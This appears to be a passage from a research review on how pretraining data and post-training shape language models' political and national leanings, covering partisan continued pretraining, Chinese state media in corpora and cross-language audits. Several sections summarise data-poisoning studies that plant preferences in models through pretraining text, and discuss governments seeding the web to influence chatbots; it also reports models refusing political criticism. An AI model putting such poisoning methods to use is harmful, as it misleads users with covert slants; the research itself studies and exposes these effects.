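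The closest comparison of base and chat models used European Parliament speeches from 2009 to 2011, in 21 languages, and calculated each model's perplexity on speeches from the parliament's eight political groupings. The base and chat scores were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.99 for the Qwen and Llama models and 0.97 for Gemma. In Llama 3.1 70B, post-training raised perplexity by 15% or 16% for all eight groupings. This made the model slightly worse at predicting parliamentary speeches but hardly changed which groupings it predicted best.

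There is no leftward shift in the manifesto rankings either. A family of parties would score 2.0 if models treated all five families equally. Averaged over the five pairs of models, social democratic parties score 3.1 both before and after post-training, while conservative parties rise from 2.5 to 2.7 and the parties furthest to the left fall from 2.0 to 1.8. These changes are small and could easily be due to chance, but if anything they go in the opposite direction to the questionnaire results.

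Lerner and Yvon define a model's political fairness as how evenly it predicts different parties' texts. They conclude that this fairness comes from pretraining and that post-training barely affects it. Their evidence for this is strong, but it is much less informative about left-right leanings, since the models favour large mainstream parties, including conservative ones, over the rest.

Even that description has exceptions. In the Portuguese parliament, all ten models predicted the Communist Party's speeches best or second best among the nine parties. In the European Parliament, they predicted the speeches of Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a right-wing Eurosceptic group, nearly as well as those of the two big mainstream groups, and better than those of the Greens or the liberals. Style explains these results more easily than ideology does.

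A model can also predict a text well without endorsing it. Lerner and Yvon measured perplexity on the speeches alone, with no user question to prompt a chat version's usual assistant voice. Post-training could change which views a model gives when a user asks, yet leave its knowledge of every party's language intact. The selection account predicts this combination, which would explain how the same kind of training can produce a large shift on questionnaires and almost none in perplexity.

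Differences inherited from pretraining can still put some parties at a disadvantage in translation, a task where nobody asks for the model's opinion. Lerner and Yvon found that groupings whose speeches a base model predicted poorly, as measured by higher perplexity, also tended to get worse translations from its chat version. With perplexity calculated on the translated sentence after the original, the rank correlations with one automatic measure of translation quality ran from −0.64 to −0.95. Each correlation is based on only eight groupings, so the exact values are imprecise, but the direction was the same for every model.

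Researchers could make this method a closer measure of political opinion by keeping the style of the text constant. They could write pairs of sentences that differ only in the position taken, such as "The government should raise the minimum wage" and "The government should lower the minimum wage", and compare the probabilities that a base model gives them after various neutral openings. They would need many pairs, because "raise" may be more likely than "lower" for reasons unrelated to politics. Running the same pairs on the chat version, with and without a user's question in front, would show whether post-training changes the model's preference or only the style of its answers.

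## Continued pretraining on partisan news and forum text

Comparisons between existing models can't show which text gave a model its leaning, because the models differ in many other ways. When Feng, Park and colleagues (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, 2023) gave the Political Compass Test to 14 models, the BERT family scored as more socially conservative than the GPT family. They suggested that the BERT models had learned more from books, and that older books are less liberal than the modern web. That may be right, but the two families also differ in design, some of the GPT models had gone through RLHF, and the researchers had to question the two families in different ways.

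Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids these problems. They made several copies of one model and trained each one further on text with a different political slant, a method known as continued pretraining. The copies start out identical and answer the same questions. If the copy trained on left-wing text ends up to the left of the copy trained on right-wing text, the added text is almost certainly the reason. The correlations Ceron and colleagues found can't support this conclusion, since none of their models had learned from a right-leaning corpus. But the experiment can only show that text is able to change a model's leaning, not that text caused its original leaning.

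### Six corpora and two small models

Feng and colleagues built six corpora, with left, centre and right versions of both news and Reddit posts. The news came from a collection described in *POLITICS* (2022), which contains articles on American politics that 11 outlets published between January 2000 and June 2021. The full collection has about 3.7 million articles, and a version that weights left, centre and right equally has 2.3 million. For Reddit, the researchers used existing lists of left-leaning and right-leaning forums. Their "centre" Reddit corpus came from forums that are not about politics, so it shows the effect of Reddit's style on a model more than the effect of moderate opinions. They also used a classifier to remove hateful text from the corpora.

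Each Reddit corpus contained between 0.8 and 1 million posts, or an estimated 33 to 47 million tokens based on average post length. The right-leaning corpus was about a third larger than the left-leaning one.

The two models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, were already small and old by 2023. GPT-2 predicts the next token, as chatbots do. RoBERTa learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides and cannot hold a conversation. The researchers therefore followed each of the test's 62 statements with a sentence containing a gap, which RoBERTa could fill with words such as "agree" or "disagree", and compared the total probabilities of the approving and disapproving words. GPT-2 wrote a short response to each statement, and another model classified whether the response agreed. The researchers checked 110 responses by hand. Only 80 took a clear stance, and the other model's classification was correct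 for 97% of those.

### How far the models moved

Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left or in a liberal direction, and right-leaning text generally did the opposite. The most striking shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (authoritarian) to −3.03 (libertarian). Most of the other shifts were small, and Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the leaning from a model's original training is hard to change.

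For RoBERTa, they report these average changes:

| Added text | Social axis | Economic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Feng and colleagues suggest that Reddit affected social values more because political arguments there tend to be about culture-war issues, while newspapers report more on the economy. This is plausible, but the averages are hard to interpret. One of the three Reddit corpora moved the social score by 6.00, so the average size of the three shifts must be at least 2.00. The figure of 1.60 may therefore be a net change, with leftward and rightward shifts partly cancelling out. If so, it is a poor measure of how strongly Reddit text affects a model.

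The test's scoring could also inflate shifts on the social axis. A model that gives every statement the same answer can get a strongly authoritarian score while its economic score stays at 0, so it could move more than four points on the social axis alone just by starting to vary its answers. Training on Reddit posts could easily change how likely RoBERTa is to write "agree", whatever the politics of the posts. But such a change doesn't explain well why left-leaning and right-leaning text shift the model in opposite directions, so it casts more doubt on the six-point figure than on the overall pattern.

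The researchers worried that someone could use this method to build an extremely partisan model, so they tried larger corpora and more passes through the text. RoBERTa stayed close to the centre on economic issues. Its social score changed somewhat but came nowhere near either end of the scale.

This plateau is weaker evidence than it might seem that the original leaning is hard to change. Once a model expresses views as often as they appear in its training text, further training on that text should not make it more extreme. A score near 10 also requires strong answers in the same direction on nearly every statement, and left-wing Reddit users disagree on many issues. Some of the statements, such as "The enemy of my enemy is my friend", have little to do with American party politics.

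### Text from before and after Trump's inauguration

Feng and colleagues also split each corpus at 20 January 2017, when Donald Trump first became president, and trained separate copies on the earlier and later halves. The copy trained on later text usually ended up further from the centre. They conclude that models can pick up growing polarisation in the news and on social media.

There were exceptions on economic issues. RoBERTa scored further left after training on right-leaning Reddit posts from the Trump period than on earlier ones, and GPT-2 showed a similar pattern with right-leaning news. The researchers suggest that the models had picked up Trump supporters' hostility to the economic establishment. If so, the models learned something about right-wing opinion that a simple left or right label doesn't capture.

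The comparison is not entirely fair because the two halves differ in size. The left-leaning Reddit corpus has 2.3 times as many posts from after the inauguration as before it, and the right-leaning one has 1.5 times as many, so some of the extra movement could come from the extra text. The plateau in the other experiment suggests that size alone matters little, but a comparison with equal numbers of posts would have been easy to run.

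### Effects on hate-speech and misinformation detectors

The added text also affected how well RoBERTa detected hate speech and misinformation. Feng and colleagues trained the original model and four partisan copies on the same labelled examples for each task. The left-leaning copies were slightly better at detecting hate speech against Black people, scoring about 90 out of 100, compared with 88 to 89 for the right-leaning copies. The right-leaning copies were slightly better at detecting hate speech against white people. On misinformation, left-leaning copies tended to be stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and right-leaning copies did the reverse. Most of these gaps are only a point or two, and the pattern has exceptions. For example, the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit posts was the worst of the four at detecting hate speech against men. Still,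 this may be the most convincing part of the study, because it does not depend on a questionnaire and the effects remained after further training on the same labelled examples.

### Partisan tweets and survey answers

A shift in a model's questionnaire answers doesn't show that it has learned what a political group thinks. Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *COMMUNITYLM*, tested whether models had learned this by comparing them with real voters. To find committed partisans on Twitter, they counted users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. They collected about 4.7 million tweets from each side, all posted before a national survey in April 2020.

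They then trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on each side's tweets in two ways. One pair of models started from the released GPT-2, as in Feng and colleagues' experiment, and the other pair was trained from scratch on the tweets alone. Each model completed phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" a thousand times, and a classifier scored the completions as positive, neutral or negative. The task was to predict which party's voters rated each of 30 public figures and social groups more warmly. The table shows each method's best result across several wordings.

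| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Released GPT-2, further trained on each party's tweets | 97.3% |
| Search for tweets by surname or keyword, then score them | 93.3% |
| GPT-3 Curie, told which party to answer for | 93.3% |
| GPT-2 trained from scratch on each party's tweets | 90.7% |
| Released GPT-2, told which party to answer for | 77.3% |
| Always guessing Democrats | 70.0% |
| GPT-2 trained from scratch on both parties' tweets, told which party to answer for | 55.3% |
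| Released GPT-2, further trained on both parties' tweets, told which party to answer for | 53.3% |

The models trained from scratch had no earlier leaning to build on, so partisan text was enough by itself to give them recognisably partisan attitudes. The models that started from the released GPT-2 did somewhat better, probably because GPT-2 had already been trained on text about the public figures. When these models completed "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic version gave "hero" a probability of 10.4%, while the Republican version gave it 2.1% and gave higher probabilities to "liar" and "joke".

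However, the task was fairly easy. Republicans in the survey rated Donald Trump at 78 out of 100 and Democrats rated him at 18, so a model needs only a rough idea of each side's views to answer correctly about him. The best models' most common mistake was on white people, whom the two parties rated within six points of each other. The models also copied between 65% and 70% of the best-performing pair's tweets word for word from the training data, and a simple keyword search did nearly as well as that pair. Jiang and colleagues showed that a model can reproduce the attitudes in its training text, but they provided much less evidence about whether it can extend them to questions the text never discusses.

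The pooled models are more like ordinary pretraining, since a web crawl also mixes the two sides. They did worse than guessing, even when the prompt began "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". Jiang and colleagues suspect that the two sides' feelings cancelled out. People also seldom open a tweet by announcing their party, so the phrase probably did little to steer a small model toward either party's views. GPT-3 Curie's result suggests that larger models respond much better to such prompts.

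In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) further trained copies of BERT on a week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or NPR. They then compared each model's answers with those of Americans who named that outlet as their main source of news. The correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the extra training, and the added text still helped predict the audience's answers after the researchers accounted for age, education, race and gender. But BERT had learned nothing about the pandemic from its original corpus, so some of the improvement may come from basic facts that all four outlets reported.

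### From a small partisan corpus to a web crawl

These experiments show that partisan text can cause a partisan leaning in small models. Whether they explain the leaning of today's chatbots depends on how closely continued pretraining resembles initial pretraining.

Feng and colleagues' left-leaning news corpus contained only political articles from left-leaning outlets. Their experiment therefore compares all-left text with all-right text, but the dispute is about a moderate surplus of left-leaning documents in a mostly neutral corpus.

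A large shift from training on purely partisan text is compatible with a very small one from a realistic change to the corpus. About 64% of the partisan documents in Dolma 3 lean left. If a model's leaning depended only on this share and moved in proportion to it, cutting the share to 50% would produce 14% of the shift that comes from replacing all-left text with all-right text. If that full shift were six points on the political compass's 20-point scale, balancing the corpus would move the model by about 0.8 points. This estimate is rough because proportionality is a crude assumption, and neutral text could make the true effect smaller or larger.

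The added corpora are also much smaller than a pretraining corpus. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the main pretraining mix for OLMo 2 has about 3.9 trillion tokens, more than 95% of them from the web. The full mix is roughly 100,000 times the size of one of Feng and colleagues' Reddit corpora. Their models could go through the added text up to 20 times, but even then it was tiny by pretraining standards, which would tend to make the shifts smaller than those from a full-scale partisan corpus.

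In continued pretraining, the partisan text comes last, whereas in ordinary pretraining partisan documents are scattered among everything else and a great deal of unrelated text follows each of them.

The best evidence on timing concerns text about AI rather than politics. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well or badly, and tested the models on scenarios with a safe option and a harmful one. Adding the documents later in training changed the base models more. After identical post-training, models that had seen the good examples throughout pretraining chose the harmful option 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that had seen them only in a short final stage. The final stage used about 500 million tokens of these documents, while training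 on them throughout used 5.5 billion, so late text was far more effective per token.

If political text behaves similarly, Feng and colleagues' corpora had much more influence for their size than the same text would have had in the middle of a web crawl. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how far a given amount of partisan text shifts a model. They are better evidence about the direction of the shift, since there is no obvious reason why left-leaning text would push a model to the right if it came earlier in training.

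However, developers add selected text late in training, so a political imbalance in the midtraining data could matter more than the small size of that data suggests. Dolmino 3 leans left about as much as Olmo 3's main corpus, so it could reinforce that lean but would not reverse it.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have pretrained a modern language model from scratch on several corpora with different political balances. None appears to have added partisan text to a base model and then checked whether the resulting left-right leaning survived post-training. A later experiment also used continued pretraining, adding Chinese state news to Llama 2, but it studied attitudes to governments. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) trained separate liberal and conservative models from scratch on about 69 million tokens each, including partisan news and podcasts. However, these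 are word2vec models, which represent each word as a list of numbers and cannot answer questions.

A small version of this experiment would be feasible. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch, keeping the amount of clean web text constant and adding different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. They trained each model twice to allow for chance, and each run took less than 12 hours on 16 high-end processors. Researchers could do the same with left-leaning and right-leaning text in realistic proportions, then give every model the same post-training. Models this small would be weak chatbots, but comparing them would show whether a change in the corpus still has a detectable effect after post-training.

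### Would an added leaning survive post-training?

RoBERTa and GPT-2 were never trained into assistants, so the partisan experiments omit post-training, the decisive stage according to the installation account. This gap is serious because Aldahoul and colleagues found that post-training moved three base models with different scores to nearly the same left-leaning position. If it did the same to copies of one model trained on different partisan corpora, the corpora would have little effect on the chatbots people use.

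The idealised formula for preference optimisation suggests that this training would not remove a difference in political leaning created by continued pretraining, because two copies of a model that receive the same rewards should keep the whole difference in their log-odds. The formula does not cover supervised fine-tuning, which has no penalty for moving away from the starting point.

Experiments on attitudes to companies suggest that SFT can remove much of a preference learned in pretraining. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of five sizes from scratch on data that included some text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the tokens, it raised the base models' preference for the favoured company by 19 to 21 percentage points. After SFT on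 data that did not mention the subject, a shift of 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 points in the largest, which had 1.3 billion parameters.

It is too early to conclude that large chatbots forget the opinions in their corpora. The added text repeated 40 short examples for each pair of companies, whereas a political outlook runs through many different documents and subjects. Larger models in other studies have also kept more. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that preferences from pretraining remained measurable after SFT and DPO in models of up to seven billion parameters. They warn that training from scratch may work quite differently from further training of a finished model.

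Tice and colleagues also found a large, lasting effect. After SFT and DPO, and with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, models whose training data included documents about AI systems behaving well chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for models trained on the ordinary corpus. But those documents described how an AI assistant acts, which is the role that post-training teaches. An article by a conservative columnist shows how a columnist thinks, and a model could learn that without applying it to the assistant. Partisan examples in the assistant's own voice can have broad effects. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on slanted economics answers and found that its views on unrelated subjects shifted too.

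An effect in the base model may even reverse after post-training. Training on documents about badly behaved AI systems raised the rate at which Tice and colleagues' base model chose the harmful option from 45% to 51%. After post-training, the same model chose it less often than the model trained on the ordinary corpus. Li and colleagues similarly found that 4chan text made their base models more toxic but also made the toxicity easier to remove by adjusting the models' activations. They argue that a model trained on more toxic writing forms a clearer internal representation of it, which later methods can suppress.

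Political text might have the same effect, since a model trained on more partisan writing could become better at recognising and avoiding it. This is speculative, and developers agree more clearly on what counts as toxic than on what counts as partisan. But it means that even a well-run experiment on base models could show the opposite of the effect in the finished chatbot.

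## State-controlled media and attitudes to governments

Two studies reach apparently opposite conclusions about where language models get their attitudes to countries and governments. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, argue that government control of the press already affects models' answers through their training data. Bladon and Bent (2026) trace models' preferences between countries to post-training. Neither study measures left-right leaning, but each includes a step that the experiments with partisan American text left out. Waight and colleagues gave their models some post-training after adding the slanted text, and Bladon and Bent compared base models with their chat versions.

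### Chinese state media in training corpora

China suits this kind of research because some of its official news is traceable. The central government sends newspapers scripts to print. Waight and colleagues used 530,694 newspaper articles that some of them had identified in earlier work as probably coming from such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, and call the combined set "state-coordinated media".

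They looked for this text in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus that is drawn from Common Crawl and has about 189 million documents in Chinese. For each pair of documents, they measured the overlap in five-word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either of one document by the other or of a shared source by both, and the other judged that 95% did.

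About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that named particular leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, while documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so a developer who blocked official domains would still collect most of this text. The sites with the most matches include those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching pages share stretches of official wording, and few are complete reprints. The 1.64% is therefore the share of documents with a substantial amount of official phrasing, which could include a critical article that quotes a communiqué at length.

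Waight and colleagues report that matching documents are 41 times as common in the corpus as pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That ratio compares wording found anywhere on the web with the pages of a single site. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio was about 12, which is fairer but still large.

The researchers could not search the training data of commercial models, so they tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic could complete phrases from state-coordinated media from memory. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of this media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text, and gave the models the first half of each. They counted a phrase as memorised if the model's ending differed from the real one by less than 40% of its characters. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-media phrases, a rate at least as high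 as for the other phrases.

Low rates are normal in such tests, because models memorise little of their training data word for word. A bigger problem is that official slogans also appear in foreign journalism and academic writing, so a model could complete one without training on any state media. The researchers got similar results with random short passages from the scripted articles, which is better evidence that the models had trained on those articles.

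*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's companion website, reports higher rates for newer and larger models. Some of the increase could come from the test itself, which gave the newer models a clearer instruction to continue the text, let them write four times as many tokens, and counted a match anywhere in the output.

### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues used continued pretraining on Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three sets of Chinese documents:

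- scripted news articles
- other articles from Chinese newspapers, which the state controls but had not scripted, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- general web pages from CulturaX, of similar length, with little or no overlap with state-coordinated media

The two comparison sets help separate possible causes. If any Chinese text makes a model more favorable to the Chinese government, the general web pages should have as much effect as the scripted news. The unscripted articles should also match the scripted news if ordinary reporting under censorship is enough to cause the shift.

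The researchers saved a version of each copy after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. They then gave every version and the original model the same supervised fine-tuning on 6,706 mostly English instructions with answers. All the models answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each further-trained model's answer was more favourable to China than the original model's, so a score of 50% means no difference.

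After further training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. All three sets of documents pushed the model in this direction, but scripted news had the strongest effect. For example, when asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the one trained on general web pages answered yes. After 64,000 examples of unscripted news, the model answered no and described a hybrid system. After the same number of examples of scripted news, it described China as a democratic country.

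This took very little text. The 6,400 examples held at most 512 tokens each, or 3.3 million in total, which is at most a tenth of the size of the Reddit corpora that Feng and colleagues used. But the experiment's design probably helped, because the scripted news came last in training, when text has more influence, and Llama 2 had learned little other Chinese that might have counteracted it. Waight and colleagues acknowledge the timing problem and say they do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. The 80% figure also measures only how often the answers were more favourable, so a model whose answers were very slightly more favourable to Beijing on every question would score 100%.

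The general web pages also carry state influence. When the researchers asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, the original model's answer was that they are to a certain extent. The answer from the copy trained on general web pages was an unqualified yes, and it credited China with a multi-party system. Censorship affects what ordinary people publish as well as what newspapers print, so this comparison probably understates the total effect of state control. It could also reflect opinions that Chinese writers hold for their own reasons, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

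The slant remained after SFT in English. It weakened but did not disappear when the researchers used a Chinese translation of the same SFT data. Commercial chatbots go through far more post-training, in many languages, and also through preference optimisation, which this experiment left out, so the same text could have a much smaller effect on them. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions, so the result is not specific to Llama 2.

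### Prompt language as a probe of training data

Scripted news in simplified Chinese had its largest effect on answers in Chinese. It also affected answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese, and had a weaker effect on answers in English. If text in one language mainly affects answers in that language, researchers could investigate a company's private corpus by asking its model the same question in two languages and comparing the answers. The model's design and developer are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain a difference by themselves.

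Waight and colleagues first tried this on GPT-3.5, with questions about leaders, institutions and political systems. They translated the answers so that each pair was in the same language. Nine research assistants then chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which had originally been in Chinese. They chose the Chinese answer 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

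With language models as judges, the figures for questions about China were 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o, 69% for Claude Sonnet and 88% for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model had the wider gap, which is consistent with larger models absorbing more of the slant in their data. The pattern also held for questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

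These gaps could exist without state media in the corpus if people writing in Chinese think better of China than people writing in English do. To test this, the researchers extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, such as Vietnam, Hungary and Iceland. Where the press is less free, GPT and Claude models tended to give more favorable answers about the country's leaders and institutions in the local language than in English. Where it is most free, the answers were similar in both languages or slightly more critical in the local one. National pride would explain this pattern only if it were stronger in countries with less press freedom.

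The pattern is still a correlation, as the researchers say. Countries with little press freedom may also differ in other ways, such as how much people write online in their languages, and a model trained on little Turkmen text might give blander answers in Turkmen. But the trend did not appear in the same languages for questions about the United States or China, so general blandness is not a good explanation. A shortage of local criticism is still a plausible explanation, though censorship is an obvious cause of such a shortage.

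Caution about local law may also influence models' answers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes tests of ten models by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for five freer countries, even though the testers were in Australia. In some refusals, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited laws against insulting a monarch. However, a tendency to avoid criticising certain governments should affect answers in English too, so it would create a gap between languages only if it were stronger in the local language.

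The models in the published study are now old, but the researchers have repeated the tests on newer ones. In *Model Audit*, all nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the link with press freedom still holds. Unlike the original study, these repeats leave out any question that a model refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in *Model Audit*, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of those in *Cross-National Audit*, so the results for these two models are weak evidence about the topics they refuse most often.

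Comparing a model's answers across languages measures only how its slant differs between them, so it misses any slant common to both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers were already strongly favourable to China, so it gave the more favourable answer in Chinese only 59% of the time, a score one might expect from a fairly neutral model. *Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by comparing different models' answers in the same language. By that measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

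Chinese rules on AI-generated content are a likely source of a slant that appears in every language. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports that some Chinese models, when asked about human rights or ethnic minorities in another country, recited China's official positions instead. Web text alone is unlikely to explain that behaviour.

### Deliberate seeding of the web

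State media can influence a model without any government intending it. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence of past deliberate attempts to influence models, but predicts that governments will try. Governments have a practical advantage because state outlets are usually free to read, while many independent publishers charge readers or block AI crawlers.

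State media can influence chatbots' answers more quickly through web search than through pretraining. The think tank FDD (2026) argues that chatbots that search the web often direct users to state media because much of the Western press is behind paywalls. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 AI tools on ten false pro-China claims. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English. NewsGuard, the company that ran the test, attributes this gap to the different sources and systems the tools rely on in each language. If a chatbot searches the web before answering, a gap between languages may be unrelated to its pretraining corpus.

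### Forced choices between countries

Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one, a country shoots down another's military aircraft in its airspace, and the two disagree about whether the aircraft entered deliberately. The researchers filled in the names using all 28 pairs from a set of eight countries, and asked each model which country, A or B, had acted more justifiably. A model's score for China is the log-odds of it choosing China over the other country, averaged over both orders of the names, so a positive score favours China.

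Bladon and Bent also asked which country had acted less justifiably, to separate preferences from quirks of wording. A model that favours China should choose it for one question and the other country for the opposite question, whereas a model that is merely biased towards the letter A will choose A both times. They kept a scenario only if the answers reversed in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of model and language, which left 31 of the 79 scenarios. Lowering the threshold to 50% would have kept 75 scenarios without changing the direction of the results. However, this coherence filter removes scenarios rather than models, so a base model could still answer haphazardly on a scenario that passed because most of the other models were consistent.

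The table gives the scores with English prompts and the change in score when Bladon and Bent used Chinese prompts. The base scores for Llama and Gemma are estimates based on their chat scores and the reported effects of post-training.

| Model | Developer's country | Base, English | Chat, English | Base, change in Chinese | Chat, change in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | China | −0.15 | +2.91 | +0.13 | −0.99 |
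| Baichuan 2 | China | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.32 | −0.47 |
| Yi 1.5 | China | −0.47 | −0.72 | +0.22 | +0.88 |
| GLM 4 | China | −1.47 | −0.10 | +0.81 | +0.25 |
| Llama 3 | United States | about −0.2 | −0.96 | +0.06 | +0.69 |
| Gemma 4 | United States | about −0.25 | −1.01 | +0.13 | +0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | France | −0.73 | −2.77 | +0.60 | +2.64 |

The most striking result came from Qwen, whose base version slightly favoured the other country while its chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1, a roughly 21-fold change in the odds. Bladon and Bent describe the base model's training data as mainly Chinese, so the base model should have favoured China if Chinese text were enough to produce that preference. It put more than 99% of its probability on A or B, so answers outside those two options don't explain the result. However, the model may not have followed the question, and noise could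 still hide a preference.

The results for two of the seven model families are unreliable. The base version of GLM had much stronger preferences between countries than any other base model, and post-training weakened rather than strengthened them. Bladon and Bent suspect that its developer had already trained it on instruction-style data, and they exclude it from their claim that base models are near neutral. The base version of Mistral put only 0.04% of its probability on A or B, and the chat version 9% in English, so Mistral's scores are ratios between two very unlikely answers.

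"Near neutral" also slightly understates the tilt of the other base models. All seven scored below 0 in English, and Yi's score of −0.47 means odds of about 8 to 5 against China. One might expect a small tilt against China if the models had picked up the tone of English-language news.

In six of the seven model families, post-training moved the model towards China if its developer was Chinese and away from China if its developer was Western. Yi was the exception. A pattern at least this consistent would arise by chance about one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

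Even Qwen's preference depends on the format. When Bladon and Bent let the chat models explain their reasoning before choosing, Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its final choices were split almost evenly because it tended to pick option B whichever country that was. Gemma and GLM became much more hostile to China, with scores of −4.65 and −2.47. The finding that post-training changes models' attitudes to countries is more secure than any estimate of the size of the change.

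Another test used invented countries. The chat version of Qwen rated Zhaodong, a Chinese-sounding name, highest and Bretherland, an English-sounding one, lowest. Mistral rated Bretherland highest. Post-training is very unlikely to have covered these countries, so it must have changed the models' attitudes to something broader, such as names that sound Chinese or English. The models almost certainly learned to associate such names with real cultures during pretraining, which fits the selection account.

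### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest because they make different comparisons. Waight and colleagues' audits compare two languages within one finished model, so they cannot detect a preference that post-training adds equally to both. Bladon and Bent mainly compare base and chat versions in English, so their comparison misses anything a model learned only from Chinese text. The same model could have both a gap between languages from its corpus and an overall preference from post-training.

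Bladon and Bent's own figures give some support to this view. All seven base models moved towards China when the prompts were in Chinese, by an average of 0.32. Without GLM and Mistral, the average is 0.17, which raises the odds of choosing China by about 19%. The five remaining models would all move in the same direction by chance about one time in 16, so this evidence is only suggestive. The shift also took most of these models to roughly neutral rather than to a clear preference for China.

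Base models are not supposed to have had any post-training, so their corpora are the natural explanation for this shift. The chat versions shifted by 0.52 on average, and Bladon and Bent found no statistically significant difference between the base and chat versions. With so few models and such varied results, they could easily have missed a real difference, but their data provide no good evidence that post-training creates the language gap. In Chinese, the chat versions of Qwen and Baichuan even moved away from China, which none of the nine models in *Model Audit* did.

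It is a little surprising that the base models moved so little, because Bladon and Bent had their scenarios translated in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, which ought to have encouraged a model to continue in the voice of state media. Either the models had not learned that voice well, or state media say little that is relevant to these scenarios.

Waight and colleagues asked about leaders and institutions, the subjects on which official wording is most common. Bladon and Bent used invented incidents that had to work with any two countries, which ruled out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang. A model could easily learn from state media to call the National People's Congress democratic without learning to blame Indonesia for a border clash.

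Researchers could settle much of this by giving Bladon and Bent's scenarios to the copies of Llama 2 trained on scripted news, and by using Waight and colleagues' questions, in both languages, to compare base models with their chat versions. Until then, the most reasonable interpretation is that pretraining text explains part of the difference between languages and post-training explains most of Qwen's preference for China in English.

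### How much carries over to left and right

The experiment with scripted news makes it more believable that a partisan slant in a corpus could affect a chatbot's answers, because the effect persisted after at least light post-training, but it is a poor guide to the size of a partisan effect. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the corpus and used mostly in one country. They found signs of the same mechanism in a smaller study of national vaccination schedules, so the institution need not be a news organisation.

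Left-leaning American text clearly meets only the condition about quantity. It comes from many unconnected writers who word their views differently. English is the best-represented language in most corpora, so a model trained on an argument for a higher minimum wage will also have been trained on plenty of English replies to it. Partisan documents would therefore probably have a weaker effect than the same number of scripted news documents had on Llama 2.

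It is also hard to isolate the influence of partisan text by comparing languages, because Democrats and Republicans both write in English. If a model leans further left in English than in Turkish, this is evidence that its leaning depends on the language of the corpus, but it does not show whether the cause is partisan articles, neutral reference works or the larger amount of post-training that models usually receive in English.

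Bladon and Bent's results show that a chat model can have a strong preference that was not detectable in its base version, so the same could be true of a left-right leaning. But attitudes to China mostly moved in opposite directions in Chinese and Western models, whereas Aldahoul and colleagues found that post-training took models from China, the United Arab Emirates and the United States to almost the same left-leaning score. If post-training is responsible for both, the developers' nationality cannot explain the political leaning, which would have to come from something that companies in all three countries share, such as similar aims for how an assistant should behave, example answers copied from earlier chatbots, or associations that their base models learned from much the same web.

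## What post-training adds to a pretrained leaning

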